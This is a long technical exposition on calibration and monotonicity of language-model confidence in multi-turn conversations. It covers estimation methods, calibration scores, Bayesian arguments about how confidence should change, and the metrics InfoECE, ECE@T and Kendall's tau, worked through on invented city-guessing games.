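# Calibration and monotonicity of language-model confidence across multi-turn conversations

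## What confidence means in a conversation, and the two properties asked of it

Large language models write false answers as fluently as true ones, so researchers try to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct. This estimate, a number between 0 and 1, is the model's *confidence*. Most work on confidence concerns a single question and answer. In a conversation, the model may answer several times as it receives new information, and both its answer and its confidence can change at every turn. Researchers have only recently begun to ask how confidence should change across turns and whether existing methods make it change that way.

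In a guessing game, for example, one player has a city in mind, and the model must name a city after every clue. The first four clues in the game below come from *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The last two clues, the guesses and the confidences are invented for illustration.

| Turn | New clue | Model's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
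| 1 | The city is in Asia | Tokyo | 0.02 |
| 2 | It lies inland | Delhi | 0.03 |
| 3 | Its climate is tropical | Bengaluru | 0.06 |
| 4 | It is in Southeast Asia | Chiang Mai | 0.12 |
| 5 | It is in Indonesia | Bandung | 0.30 |
| 6 | It lies south of Jakarta and has a famous botanical garden | Bogor | 0.95 |

Each number applies to the answer beside it. The 0.12 at turn 4 is an estimate of the chance that Chiang Mai is right, and doesn't directly measure the chance that Bogor is. Zhang, Yang and colleagues separate confidence in this sense from *uncertainty*, which describes how much the model's possible answers to a question vary.

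### How to obtain the number

The simplest method, *verbalized confidence*, is to show the model a question and its proposed answer and ask for a score from 0 to 100, which the researcher divides by 100. Zhang, Yang and colleagues use one version that asks for the score immediately and another that asks for step-by-step reasoning first. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, also tried asking for several guesses with a probability for each, and asking for a phrase such as "likely", which they converted to a number using a survey of 123 people. These methods need only the model's written output, so they work on commercial models whose internals are closed. But the stated confidence is itself generated text, and nothing in the procedure makes it match how often the model is right.

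*Self-consistency* estimates confidence from repeated answers instead of asking the model to state it. The researcher samples an answer to the same question many times, say 20, with some randomness in the choice of words, and takes the share of samples that agree with the answer being scored. If 9 of 20 samples at turn 4 name Chiang Mai, the confidence in Chiang Mai is 0.45. This measures how concentrated the model's answers are, which can differ from how good they are. If all 20 samples name Chiang Mai, the confidence is 1, even if the clues fit fifty other cities.

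*Sequence likelihood* uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer as it wrote them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, a different group from the one behind the guessing game, compute it as

$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{w \in r}\log p(w \mid \text{preceding text})\right)$$

where *r* is the answer, |*r*| its length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and *w* runs over those tokens. The formula gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.4 and 0.9 has a raw probability of 0.36 and a length-adjusted one of √0.36 = 0.6. Without the adjustment, long answers would score low merely for being long. A different difficulty remains. As Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, note, "Washington" and "George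 Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, yet they compete with each other for probability.

The same paper introduced *P(True)*, which avoids the wording problem with a true-or-false question. After the model proposes an answer, the researcher repeats the question with that answer in a second prompt, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability that the model assigns to "True". For the models that Kadavath and colleagues tested, the largest with 52 billion parameters, these values were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 0.5 when the prompt contained no worked examples, but adding examples improved them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues propose a variant, P(Sufficient), in which the researcher asks the model whether the information so far establishes the answer.

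The last method estimates confidence from the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to choosing a word, rather than from its words. Zhang, Li and colleagues average the final layer's activations over the input and train a small two-layer classifier to turn the result into a confidence, without changing the language model. They group answers from the same turn with similar sequence likelihoods and train the classifier to predict the share of correct answers in each group, rather than whether each single answer was right. The method needs answers already marked right or wrong and access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on closed models.

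These methods can give very different scores for the same answer, so saying that a model is confident means little without naming the method. In one comparison on city-guessing games, Zhang, Yang and colleagues scored a single set of answers from Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 Meta model with publicly available weights. The average confidence was 0.71 when verbalized, 0.52 by self-consistency and 0.88 by P(True).

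### Calibration and how to score it

What would make one of these numbers better than another? The usual standard is calibration. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give, a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 gets 80 of them right. Formally,

$$P(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

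Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so the wrong answer of Chiang Mai doesn't show that 0.12 was miscalibrated. To check that, one would have to play many games, gather the answers with confidence near 0.12, and count how many were right.

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) turns that check into a single figure. The researcher groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a model gives ten answers:

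- four with confidence 0.3, of which one is correct, so the accuracy is 0.25 and the gap 0.05;
- six with confidence 0.9, of which four are correct, so the accuracy is 0.67 and the gap 0.23.

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.23, or 0.16, where zero would be perfect. Ten answers are far too few to judge whether a model is calibrated, because a perfectly calibrated model that gives six independent answers at 0.9 will get four or fewer right about 11% of the time. ECE also depends on how the predictions are grouped. Guo and colleagues use confidence intervals of equal width, whereas Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each of ten groups, so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

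The *Brier score* needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

For the same ten answers, the correct one at 0.3 confidence contributes 0.49 and the three wrong ones contribute 0.09 each. The four correct answers at 0.9 confidence contribute 0.01 each and the two wrong ones contribute 0.81 each. The total is 2.42, so the Brier score is 2.42/10 = 0.242.

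Both scores are needed because ECE can be perfect even when the confidences are useless for telling good answers from bad. Five of the ten answers were correct, so the model would have had an ECE of 0 if it had reported 0.5 every time. Tian and colleagues make this point with a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50%. The constant 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, slightly worse than the model's 0.242, because the Brier score also rewards confidences that separate right answers from wrong ones. It rewards calibration as well, so replacing 0.3 and 0.9 with the accuracies of their groups, 0.25 and 0.67, would lower the score to 0.208.

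Researchers have mostly studied calibration on single questions. Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks were more accurate than their predecessors but much worse calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Tian and colleagues found that when chat models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 stated their confidence, it was typically better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers, often with half the expected calibration error.

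Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that a single score of this kind leaves out much of what matters once a user is present. Users often omit part of the question. "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" has different answers in different countries, and a model that knows every release date still can't tell which one the user wants. The model could ask a follow-up question, but single-turn work doesn't allow for one. Follow-up questions also blur the traditional line between doubt that more information could remove and doubt that it could not, because whether a doubt can be removed now depends on whether the conversation continues. Where doubt remains, Kirchhof and colleagues want the model to explain which possibilities are still open and what would settle them. They accept that a well-calibrated number is preferable when the reader is another program, which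 can compare a number with a threshold far more easily than it can interpret a paragraph.

### What the confidence is about

Once the answer can change, "confidence" becomes ambiguous, and many apparent disagreements between experiments come down to this.

*Current-answer confidence*, which the table shows, is the model's confidence in whatever it answers at a given turn. It rises from 0.30 to 0.95 between turns 5 and 6, but the first value is for Bandung and the second is for Bogor, so the model has not become more confident in an earlier answer.

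*Fixed-answer confidence* follows one answer or claim through the whole conversation. Suppose that at turn 5 the model would have given Bogor 0.10. Its fixed-answer confidence in Bogor then rises from 0.10 to 0.95 with the last clue, and its confidence in Bandung must fall from 0.30 to 0.05 or less, because the two cities can't both be right. A researcher with the answer key can follow the true answer, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues do alongside the current answer. A deployed system has no answer key, but it can still follow a claim chosen in advance, such as that a given contract is valid.

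*Outcome confidence* is confidence, partway through a task, that the task will succeed. At turn 2 the model might put 0.03 on Delhi and, without contradiction, 0.9 on naming the right city within ten turns. This third kind matters most for *agents*, systems in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, for instance by searching or operating other software. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) complain in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that most research on uncertainty still centres on single-turn question answering, even as such agents take on highly complex tasks.

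### The two properties

Zhang, Yang and colleagues, at Cambridge and Fudan, proposed in January 2026 that confidence in a conversation should have two properties. The first is *per-turn calibration*, meaning that at each turn, answers given with confidence *c* should be correct a fraction *c* of the time. Zhang, Li and colleagues state this strict form explicitly. The Cambridge and Fudan group uses a looser version, in which average confidence should match accuracy among answers from about the same point in their conversations. The second property is *monotonicity*, meaning that confidence should typically not fall from one turn to the next as relevant information accumulates.

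A model can have either property without the other. A model that reported 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95 over the first three turns of every city game would be monotone but far too confident. A model calibrated at every turn across many games may still lower its confidence within one of them.

The second idea has a precursor in work by Kadavath and colleagues, who trained a model to predict the probability that it would get a question right before it had proposed any answer. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, their 52-billion-parameter model predicted an 18% chance of answering correctly. The prediction rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. On mathematical word problems, the predicted probability generally rose as the prompt revealed more of a correct hint, and it fell when the hint belonged to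 a different problem.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues want both properties for a system that uses its confidence to decide when to ask a clarifying question, when to use a tool such as a search engine, and when to commit to an answer. Suppose the system commits at 0.9 or above and keeps asking questions below that. If its confidence is calibrated at every turn, no more than about one in ten of the answers that reach the threshold at any given turn will be wrong. If 0.9 really corresponds to 0.5, half may be wrong. Monotonicity is supposed to prevent a different error, in which a system reaches 0.92, receives another useful clue, drops to 0.70 and goes back to asking questions although it has more information than before. Both properties would plausibly help, but the paper does not test this. The researchers measure only the confidences themselves and leave the effect on users to later studies.

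The proposal applies only to conversations in which every turn adds information that bears on the task and the model can give an answer at every turn that a researcher can mark right or wrong. The opening question may be vague, as in the city game, where clues eliminate candidates, or it may have one definite answer that is hard to find, as in a quiz where each clue is easier than the last. The model doesn't choose what to ask during the test, because the dialogue is the same for every model. The setting excludes topic changes, corrections, and users who argue for a wrong answer, whose arguments should not change the model's confidence.

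Zhang, Yang and colleagues add a third condition, that confidence should increase over the turns and come closer to the true accuracy. The first two conditions describe the conversation, but this one mostly repeats the monotonicity requirement, even though it is listed as a characteristic of the task. Experiments on such conversations can therefore test whether a method's confidence rises, but a separate argument is needed for why it should.

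## What probability theory says about confidence as information arrives

One standard for how confidence should move is how it would move in an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which gives every possible answer a probability and knows how probable each clue would be if each answer were true. When a clue arrives, the reasoner applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each answer's probability by the probability of the clue given that answer, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Language models only approximate this at best, but it makes little sense to require them to have a property that the ideal reasoner lacks. Whether we should expect the ideal reasoner's confidence to rise depends on what the confidence is about.

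### A fixed claim

Take a claim *H*, such as "the city is Bogor", and let *m* run over the messages that might come next. The reasoner's expected confidence in *H* after the next message is

$$\sum_m P(m)\,P(H \mid m) = \sum_m P(H \text{ and } m) = P(H),$$

which is its confidence now. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*, and another name for it is conservation of expected evidence. If the reasoner could expect to be more confident after the next message, it would already have grounds to be more confident.

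*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turns the property into a test of language models' reasoning. The paper informally describes the property as meaning that the direction of a change in belief can't be predicted, but strictly it applies to the average change. For example, a reasoner who is 90% sure of a claim and about to learn whether it is true will probably become more confident. Its confidence rises by 10 percentage points nine times in ten and falls by 90 points one time in ten, so the average change is zero.

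Outcome confidence also concerns a fixed claim, that the task will succeed. It should therefore not rise on average across a fair sample of tasks, including those that fail. If an agent's outcome confidence does rise on average, it was too low at the start or too high at the end.

The property also limits how much confidence in a fixed claim should move. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, show that a Bayesian's movement of belief and reduction in uncertainty are equal in expectation. For a single message that changes confidence from *p* to *q*, the martingale property gives

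$$E[(q-p)^2] = p(1-p) - E[q(1-q)].$$

The left side is the expected squared movement. The right side is the expected fall in uncertainty, measured by *p*(1−*p*), which is largest at *p* = 0.5. The equality also holds over several messages when the squared movements are added together.

This makes a very smooth climb suspicious. If confidence in a claim rises from 0.50 to 0.99 in 49 steps of 0.01, the squared movements add up to 0.0049, while uncertainty falls by 0.24. That could happen once by chance, but if it happened with claim after claim, the model would not be updating like an ideal reasoner, even though its confidence would be monotone.

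### The best current answer

Current-answer confidence does rise on average, or at least doesn't fall, because the reasoner can change its answer. Let *a* be the most probable answer now. Whatever message arrives, the most probable answer afterwards is at least as probable as *a*, so

$$\sum_m P(m)\,\max_i P(i \mid m) \;\ge\; \sum_m P(m)\,P(a \mid m) = P(a).$$

This is Jensen's inequality applied to the maximum, and also a special case of a theorem about decisions. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer the probability based on more evidence, if the one based on less is also correct relative to its own evidence. The statistician I. J. Good replied in 1967 with a proof that someone who makes a free observation before choosing can expect to do at least as well as someone who chooses without it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value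 of Evidence*, reconstructs the proof and finds forerunners in Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected value of choosing is the confidence in the best answer, and Good's theorem becomes the inequality above. Good assumed that the observer learns something for certain. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to uncertain information, which is closer to what a user's remarks provide.

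Confidence in the best answer rises on average only because new information might change which answer is best. Suppose the reasoner puts 0.90 on Bogor, and the next clue will change that to either 0.95 or 0.60. Bogor remains the best answer in both cases, so the expected confidence stays at exactly 0.90, with a six-in-seven chance of rising to 0.95 and a one-in-seven chance of falling to 0.60.

Confidence can fall further when the reasoner switches answers. Suppose answer A has probability 0.7, B, C and D have 0.1 each, and the next clue will settle whether the answer is A.

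| Confidence in | Before the clue | After, if the answer is A | After, if it is not A | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| B (likewise C and D) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| The best current answer | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

The averages weight the two outcomes by 0.7 and 0.3. Each fixed answer keeps its probability on average, while confidence in the best answer rises on average from 0.70 to 0.80. But in three games out of ten the clue rules A out, and current-answer confidence rightly drops from 0.70 to 0.33. The clue is true and relevant, and switching answers raises the reasoner's accuracy in those games from zero to one third. If it still reported 0.70, it would be badly overconfident.

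The same reasoning can justify the drop from 0.92 to 0.70 that monotonicity is supposed to prevent. If a system had put 0.92 on one city, 0.056 on a second and 0.024 on all the others combined, a clue that eliminated the first city would leave 0.70 on the second (0.056/0.08). Asking another question would then be sensible.

### The true answer

When a researcher follows confidence in the true answer *H*, the average covers only the messages that arrive when *H* is true, so each message has weight *P*(*m* | *H*) instead of *P*(*m*). By Bayes' rule, *P*(*m* | *H*) = *P*(*m*)*P*(*H* | *m*)/*P*(*H*), which gives

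$$\sum_m P(m \mid H)\,P(H \mid m) = \frac{1}{P(H)}\sum_m P(m)\,P(H \mid m)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{P(H)}\Big(\sum_m P(m)\,P(H \mid m)\Big)^2 = P(H).$$

The inequality holds because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. So confidence in the true answer rises on average, unless the message is uninformative about *H*. This is consistent with the martingale property, which also averages over the cases where *H* is false.

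Francetich and Kreps (2014) prove the same result differently in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*. None of the many colleagues they asked in economics and statistics claimed to know the result, though none found it surprising. The proof holds even if the reasoner's starting probabilities are poor, but it requires the reasoner to know how probable each message is under each answer, which a language model may not know.

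Their own example shows how poorly an average can predict a single case. Alice thinks a die is fair with probability 0.9 and loaded with probability 0.1. A loaded die would show five with probability 1/5, and each other number with probability 4/25. If the die really is loaded, a five raises her confidence that it is loaded to 0.118, and any other number lowers it to 0.096. Her average confidence after one throw is 0.1006, slightly above where she started, even though it falls 80% of the time.

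Francetich and Kreps also bound the chance that the reasoner's confidence in the true answer ever falls very low. If that confidence starts at 0.5, their bound implies that the chance of its ever falling below 0.01 is at most about 15%. *Posterior Probabilities: Dominance and Optimism* (2022) shows that the reasoner's confidence in an answer is at least as likely to pass any given threshold, such as 0.9, when that answer is true as it is overall.

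Confidence in a given wrong answer need not fall steadily as information arrives. *Posterior Probabilities* (Hart and Rinott, 2022) shows that even the average confidence in that answer can rise and fall many times, in cases as simple as repeated coin tosses. In the city game, if the city is Bogor, the clue "it's in Indonesia" should raise confidence in Bandung, a wrong answer, and only a later clue should lower it.

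A much stronger guarantee for the true answer holds when truthful clues only eliminate candidates. Suppose a clue leaves a set *S* of candidates standing and was equally likely to come up for each of them. Bayes' rule then sets the other candidates to zero and rescales the rest:

$$P(\text{true answer} \mid \text{clue}) = \frac{P(\text{true answer})}{P(S)} \;\ge\; P(\text{true answer}).$$

A truthful clue can't eliminate the true answer, and *P*(*S*) is at most 1, so the probability of the true answer never falls. In the example above, if the answer is B, the clue that rules out A raises confidence in B from 0.10 to 0.33, while confidence in the current answer drops from 0.70 to 0.33. This fits the finding by Zhang, Yang and colleagues that models' confidence rises more consistently when it concerns the true answer.

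If a clue works by elimination and doesn't rule out the current best answer, that answer remains the best and its probability rises or stays the same. A fall in confidence in the current answer is therefore a mistake if the answer hasn't changed, but may be correct if the clue has eliminated the old answer.

A true clue can lower the probability of the correct answer if the clue is not equally likely for each surviving candidate. Suppose only Bogor and Bandung are left, at 0.5 each, and the next clue is that the city has a well-known university, which is true of both. If whoever chooses the clues would mention this in 40% of games about Bandung and 20% of games about Bogor, Bogor's probability should fall to 1/3, even if Bogor is the answer. This can happen at any turn when people choose which clues to give, rather than giving clues that mechanically cross names off a list.

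### How calibration and monotonicity are related

Per-turn calibration ties average confidence to accuracy. In a calibrated model, averaging the confidence *c* over all the answers at turn *t* gives

$$E[c_t] = E[P(\text{correct} \mid c_t)] = \text{accuracy at turn } t.$$

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80, a calibrated model's average confidence must also rise from 0.70 to 0.80, but its confidence in any single conversation can rise or fall. The ideal reasoner in the A, B, C, D game is calibrated before and after the clue, yet its confidence falls in 30% of games.

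Monotonicity can't ensure even rough calibration, because it depends only on the order of the confidence values. Halving or squaring every value would preserve that order.

Requiring both properties together doesn't solve the problem either. A model could ignore the content of the conversation and report the typical accuracy for each turn, 0.70 before the clue and 0.80 after it. If its answers are as good as the ideal reasoner's, it is perfectly calibrated at each turn and its confidence rises in every game, but that confidence doesn't help in telling which answers to trust. After the clue, the ideal reasoner has a Brier score of 0.067, because it is certain when A is confirmed and reports 0.33 otherwise. The model that goes by turn number scores 0.16, which is more than twice as bad.

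The conflict is unavoidable in this game. Once A is eliminated, no guess can be right more than one time in three. A model that reported 0.70 before the clue and must not go lower afterwards can stay calibrated only by reporting the same confidence in some of these games as in games where the clue confirmed A, which means discarding part of what the clue revealed.

### What should happen to confidence in wrong answers

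Monotonicity of current-answer confidence covers wrong answers as well as right ones. Yet research on how people and animals make decisions suggests that the two should part company as evidence gets stronger. In the standard model, an observer has to say which of two patches has the higher contrast. The true difference is Δ, which is positive if the right patch is higher. The observer has access only to a noisy version,

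$$d = \Delta + \varepsilon,$$

where ε is random noise. It answers "right" if *d* is positive and "left" if *d* is negative, and it is more confident the further *d* is from zero.

When Δ is large and positive, *d* is usually far above zero, so right answers come with high confidence. An answer is wrong only when the noise outweighs Δ. Noise that large rarely exceeds Δ by much, so *d* is usually just below zero, where confidence is low. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, increasing Δ from 0.5 to 2 raises the average distance between *d* and zero from 1.01 to 2.06 for right answers and lowers it from 0.64 to 0.37 for wrong ones. On a graph of confidence against strength of evidence, the lines for right and wrong answers start together and spread apart, a shape researchers call the *folded X*.

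Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, looked for this shape in four models that accept images as well as text. They measured confidence as the gap between the *logits*, the raw scores a model assigns to its two possible answers before choosing one. The models compared the contrast of two patches or the size of two circles, or classified a shape as more angular or more round. Some also chose which of two cities had the larger population, using only what they had learned in training.

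This kind of model always gives the same logits for the same image, so it lacks the usual noise. The researchers used variation between images instead, making many images with the same strength of evidence but different irrelevant details, such as the grain of a patch or the exact position of a circle.

The table shows some of the slopes. A positive slope means confidence rose as the evidence got stronger. The units differ between tasks and models, so only the signs are comparable.

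| Model | Task | Slope on right answers | Slope on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Contrast | +8.08 | −1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Circle size | +7.21 | −3.70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | City population | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Contrast | +48.7 | flat |
| Gemma 3 12B | City population | +0.68 | −0.59 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Contrast | +58.5 | −12.8 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | Contrast | +13.8 | −19.1 |

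The folded X appeared in every combination of model and simple task that the researchers analysed except Gemma 3 on the contrast task. They excluded Gemma 4's results on circle size because its accuracy was only 50.9%. Gemini Flash 3 reasons in words before it answers, which pushes its logits to extremes, so they cut off its reasoning at 90% of its length and asked for an answer then.

The folded X is a stricter test than calibration, because a score can match accuracy well without coming from anything like the ideal observer's *d*. Its presence here is some evidence that these logits behave like *d*. The logits also predicted which answers were right among images of equal difficulty. But Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish a true probability of being correct from a raw measure of evidence that puts answers in the same order.

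In a further experiment, the researchers showed Qwen its earlier answers to the contrast task and told it to withhold any it judged less than 60% likely to be right. It withheld 87.7% of them. The answers it kept were right 99.95% of the time, but those it withheld were right 91.2% of the time, far above the 60% limit. The researchers had chosen 60% because looser instructions made the model keep nearly everything and stricter ones made it withhold nearly everything. So the model's confidence was good for ranking its answers, but it didn't apply the 60% limit as a probability.

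The folded X did not appear in a harder task, in which Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 answered questions about blurred pictures of simple objects. Confidence on wrong answers stayed roughly flat as the pictures got clearer, and in Qwen's counting task it rose. Kumaran and colleagues don't regard this as a failure of the theory, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, so the theory makes no definite prediction. That is reasonable, but it means we can't yet conclude much about complex tasks from the pattern. Conversations have the same problem, since there is no agreed scale for the strength of a clue. The experiments also compared separate questions rather than successive turns, so they don't test monotonicity directly. They do suggest that a rise in a model's confidence isn't a sign of good reasoning if it is just as fast on wrong answers as on right ones.

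### When it is reasonable to expect a rise

Monotonicity is most defensible as an expectation about averages. Zhang, Yang and colleagues write that confidence should "typically" not fall, and they designed their tasks so that clues help. In their guessing games, they kept only dialogues in which a model eventually found the right answer and judged that no other answer fitted. Accuracy should rise over such dialogues, and if it does, a method whose average confidence stays flat must be miscalibrated at some turn. A researcher can detect this without knowing the right confidence for any particular game.

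Elsewhere, the same paper requires confidence that "consistently increases" as useful information arrives, which is too strong a requirement for confidence in the current answer. Even in solvable dialogues, this confidence can justifiably fall, because a wrong guess often has to be eliminated before the right one can replace it. A fall can also improve calibration if the model starts out overconfident. If its accuracy rises from 0.1 to 0.2 while its confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the gap between them shrinks from 0.8 to 0.3.

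Scoring every conversation for monotonicity can rank a worse method above a better one. If each A, B, C, D game scores 1 when confidence rises and −1 when it falls, the ideal reasoner averages 0.4, while the model whose confidence depends only on the turn number gets a perfect 1.

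## How the two properties are measured

Researchers measure calibration in conversations with three scores and monotonicity with one. All four scores use the same record, which lists the confidence in each answer and whether it was right. The three short city games below are invented.

| Game | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, wrong | 0.4, wrong | 0.4, right | 0.8, right |
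| B | 0.2, wrong | 0.6, wrong | 0.4, wrong | 0.8, right |
| C | 0.6, right | 0.8, right | – | – |

### The four formulas

*InfoECE*, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues introduced, groups answers by how far through the conversation they come. Turn *i* of a conversation with *L* turns has the level *i*/*L*, so turn 1 of game C and turn 2 of game A both have level 0.5. The researcher divides the levels into *B* groups and compares average confidence with accuracy in each:

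$$\text{InfoECE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Suppose one group of five answers covers levels up to 0.5 and another group of five covers levels above it. Average confidence is 0.40 in the first group and 0.64 in the second, while accuracy is 0.20 and 0.80. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are therefore 0.20 and 0.16, and InfoECE is their average, (0.20 + 0.16)/2 = 0.18.

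*ECE@T*, from Zhang, Li and colleagues, is the ordinary expected calibration error for the answers at a single turn *T*. If *n* answers exist at turn *T* and *n*ₖ of them fall in confidence group *k*, then

$$\text{ECE@}T = \sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\left|\text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k\right|$$

At turn 1, the two answers with confidence 0.2 are both wrong, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2. The one answer with confidence 0.6 is right, so its gap is 0.4. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives ECE@1 = ⅔ × 0.2 + ⅓ × 0.4 = 0.27. The values for turns 2, 3 and 4 are 0.40, 0.10 and 0.20.

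*ECE@D* is the same calculation for the answers from all turns pooled together.

| Confidence | Answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Weighting each gap by its number of answers gives an ECE@D of 0.14.

For monotonicity, Zhang, Yang and colleagues use *Kendall's tau*, an old statistic for how well two orderings agree. It compares every pair of turns in a conversation, including turns that are far apart. A pair is concordant if the later turn has the higher confidence and discordant if it has the lower. For one conversation,

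$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{L(L-1)/2}$$

and the reported score is the average over conversations. Game A has six pairs, of which five are concordant and one is a tie, so its tau is 5/6 = 0.83. Game B has five concordant pairs and one discordant pair, which gives 4/6 = 0.67. Game C has a single pair and scores 1. The average is 0.83. Both groups of researchers multiply their scores by 100 in their tables.

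### InfoECE and ECE@T can disagree completely

InfoECE depends only on averages, so it can't show whether the confident answers are the right ones. Suppose half the answers at one turn and one level are right, and the model gives confidence 0 to all the right answers and confidence 1 to all the wrong ones. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so the InfoECE is 0. But accuracy is 1 for the answers with confidence 0, and 0 for those with confidence 1. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 1 in both groups, so ECE@T is 1, the worst possible value.

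InfoECE can also be high when ECE@T is low. Suppose a game ends as soon as the model guesses right, and every guess has a 50% chance of being right. A model that always reports a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated at every turn, because it guesses right in half of the games that reach that turn. But the only right guess in each game is the last one. If one level group contains all the final turns and no others, accuracy is 1 in that group and 0 in the rest. Confidence and accuracy then differ by 0.5 in every group, so InfoECE is 0.5 while ECE@T is 0.

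This happens because the level depends on when the game ended, which the model couldn't have known at the time. The distortion should be smaller in the city games of Zhang, Yang and colleagues, where requiring that no other answer fits rules out most lucky guesses.

An InfoECE of 0.2 and an ECE@2 of 0.2 therefore don't describe equally good models. InfoECE compares averages at each level, and errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so the gap at a level can't exceed the ordinary ECE of the same answers. A large gap still proves that the confidences at that level are wrong, but a small gap proves little because it may only mean that the errors cancelled.

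The formula also limits how large the score can be, which helps when checking published figures. A group with accuracy 0.5 can't have a gap above 0.5. For Llama 3.1 70B on one set of quiz questions, Zhang, Yang and colleagues report an InfoECE of 96% and an accuracy of 48%. That would require confidence near 1 at levels where the model was almost always wrong and near 0 where it was almost always right. In the same row, confidence mostly rises as the clues get easier, so the 96% is almost certainly an error.

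### Calibration at every turn implies calibration overall

Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that a model calibrated at every turn is also calibrated when all its answers are pooled. Take all the answers with confidence *c* and split them by turn. By assumption, a fraction *c* of them is right at each turn, so

$$P(\text{correct} \mid c) = \sum_t P(\text{correct} \mid c, t)\,P(t \mid c) = c\sum_t P(t \mid c) = c.$$

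The last step holds because the probabilities of the turns add up to 1.

A model can have an ECE@D of 0 and still be miscalibrated at every turn. Suppose a model reports a confidence of 0.7 for every answer in two-turn conversations, and its accuracy is 0.8 at the first turn and 0.6 at the second. Its accuracy over both turns is 0.7, so ECE@D is 0, but it is underconfident by 0.1 at the first turn and overconfident by 0.1 at the second. The first turn's underconfidence does not help a user who relies only on the model's second-turn confidence, perhaps after a disagreement.

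The theorem has a version for imperfect models. If the confidence groups are the same at every turn, ECE@D can't exceed the average of the ECE@T values, weighted by the number of answers at each turn. In the three city games that average is 0.26, nearly twice the pooled 0.14. Part of the difference comes from the two answers with confidence 0.6. The one at turn 1 is right and the one at turn 2 is wrong, so pooling mostly cancels their large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

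A low pooled error can also hide a high error at one turn in real models. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained one version of their activation-based classifier to reduce the pooled error instead of the error at each turn. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, this version had a pooled error (ECE@D) of 6.2% but an error at turn 2 (ECE@2) of 16.3%. Every conversation in the test reached turn 2, so the high figure doesn't come from a small subset of conversations. The pooled score alone would have made the method seem safe to use after a user's first objection.

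### What Kendall's tau counts

Like monotonicity, tau depends only on the order of the confidences. The sequences 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.10, 0.50, 0.99 both score 1, although the clues barely changed the first model's confidence and made the second nearly certain. A model can also have a tau of 1 and still be overconfident. If it is right half the time at each of five turns while its confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, its tau is 1 and its average overconfidence is 0.2.

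Ties are a further difficulty. Monotonicity requires only that confidence not fall, but a tau of 1 requires it to rise at every turn. Tied pairs add nothing to the numerator and still count in the denominator. Consider the confidences

0.90, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95.

If five confidence values never fall, and six of their ten pairs are concordant and four are ties, tau is 0.6. Tau is also 0.6 for a ten-turn conversation in which confidence rises through the first nine turns and then drops below its starting value at the tenth, because 36 pairs are concordant and 9 are discordant, giving (36 − 9)/45.

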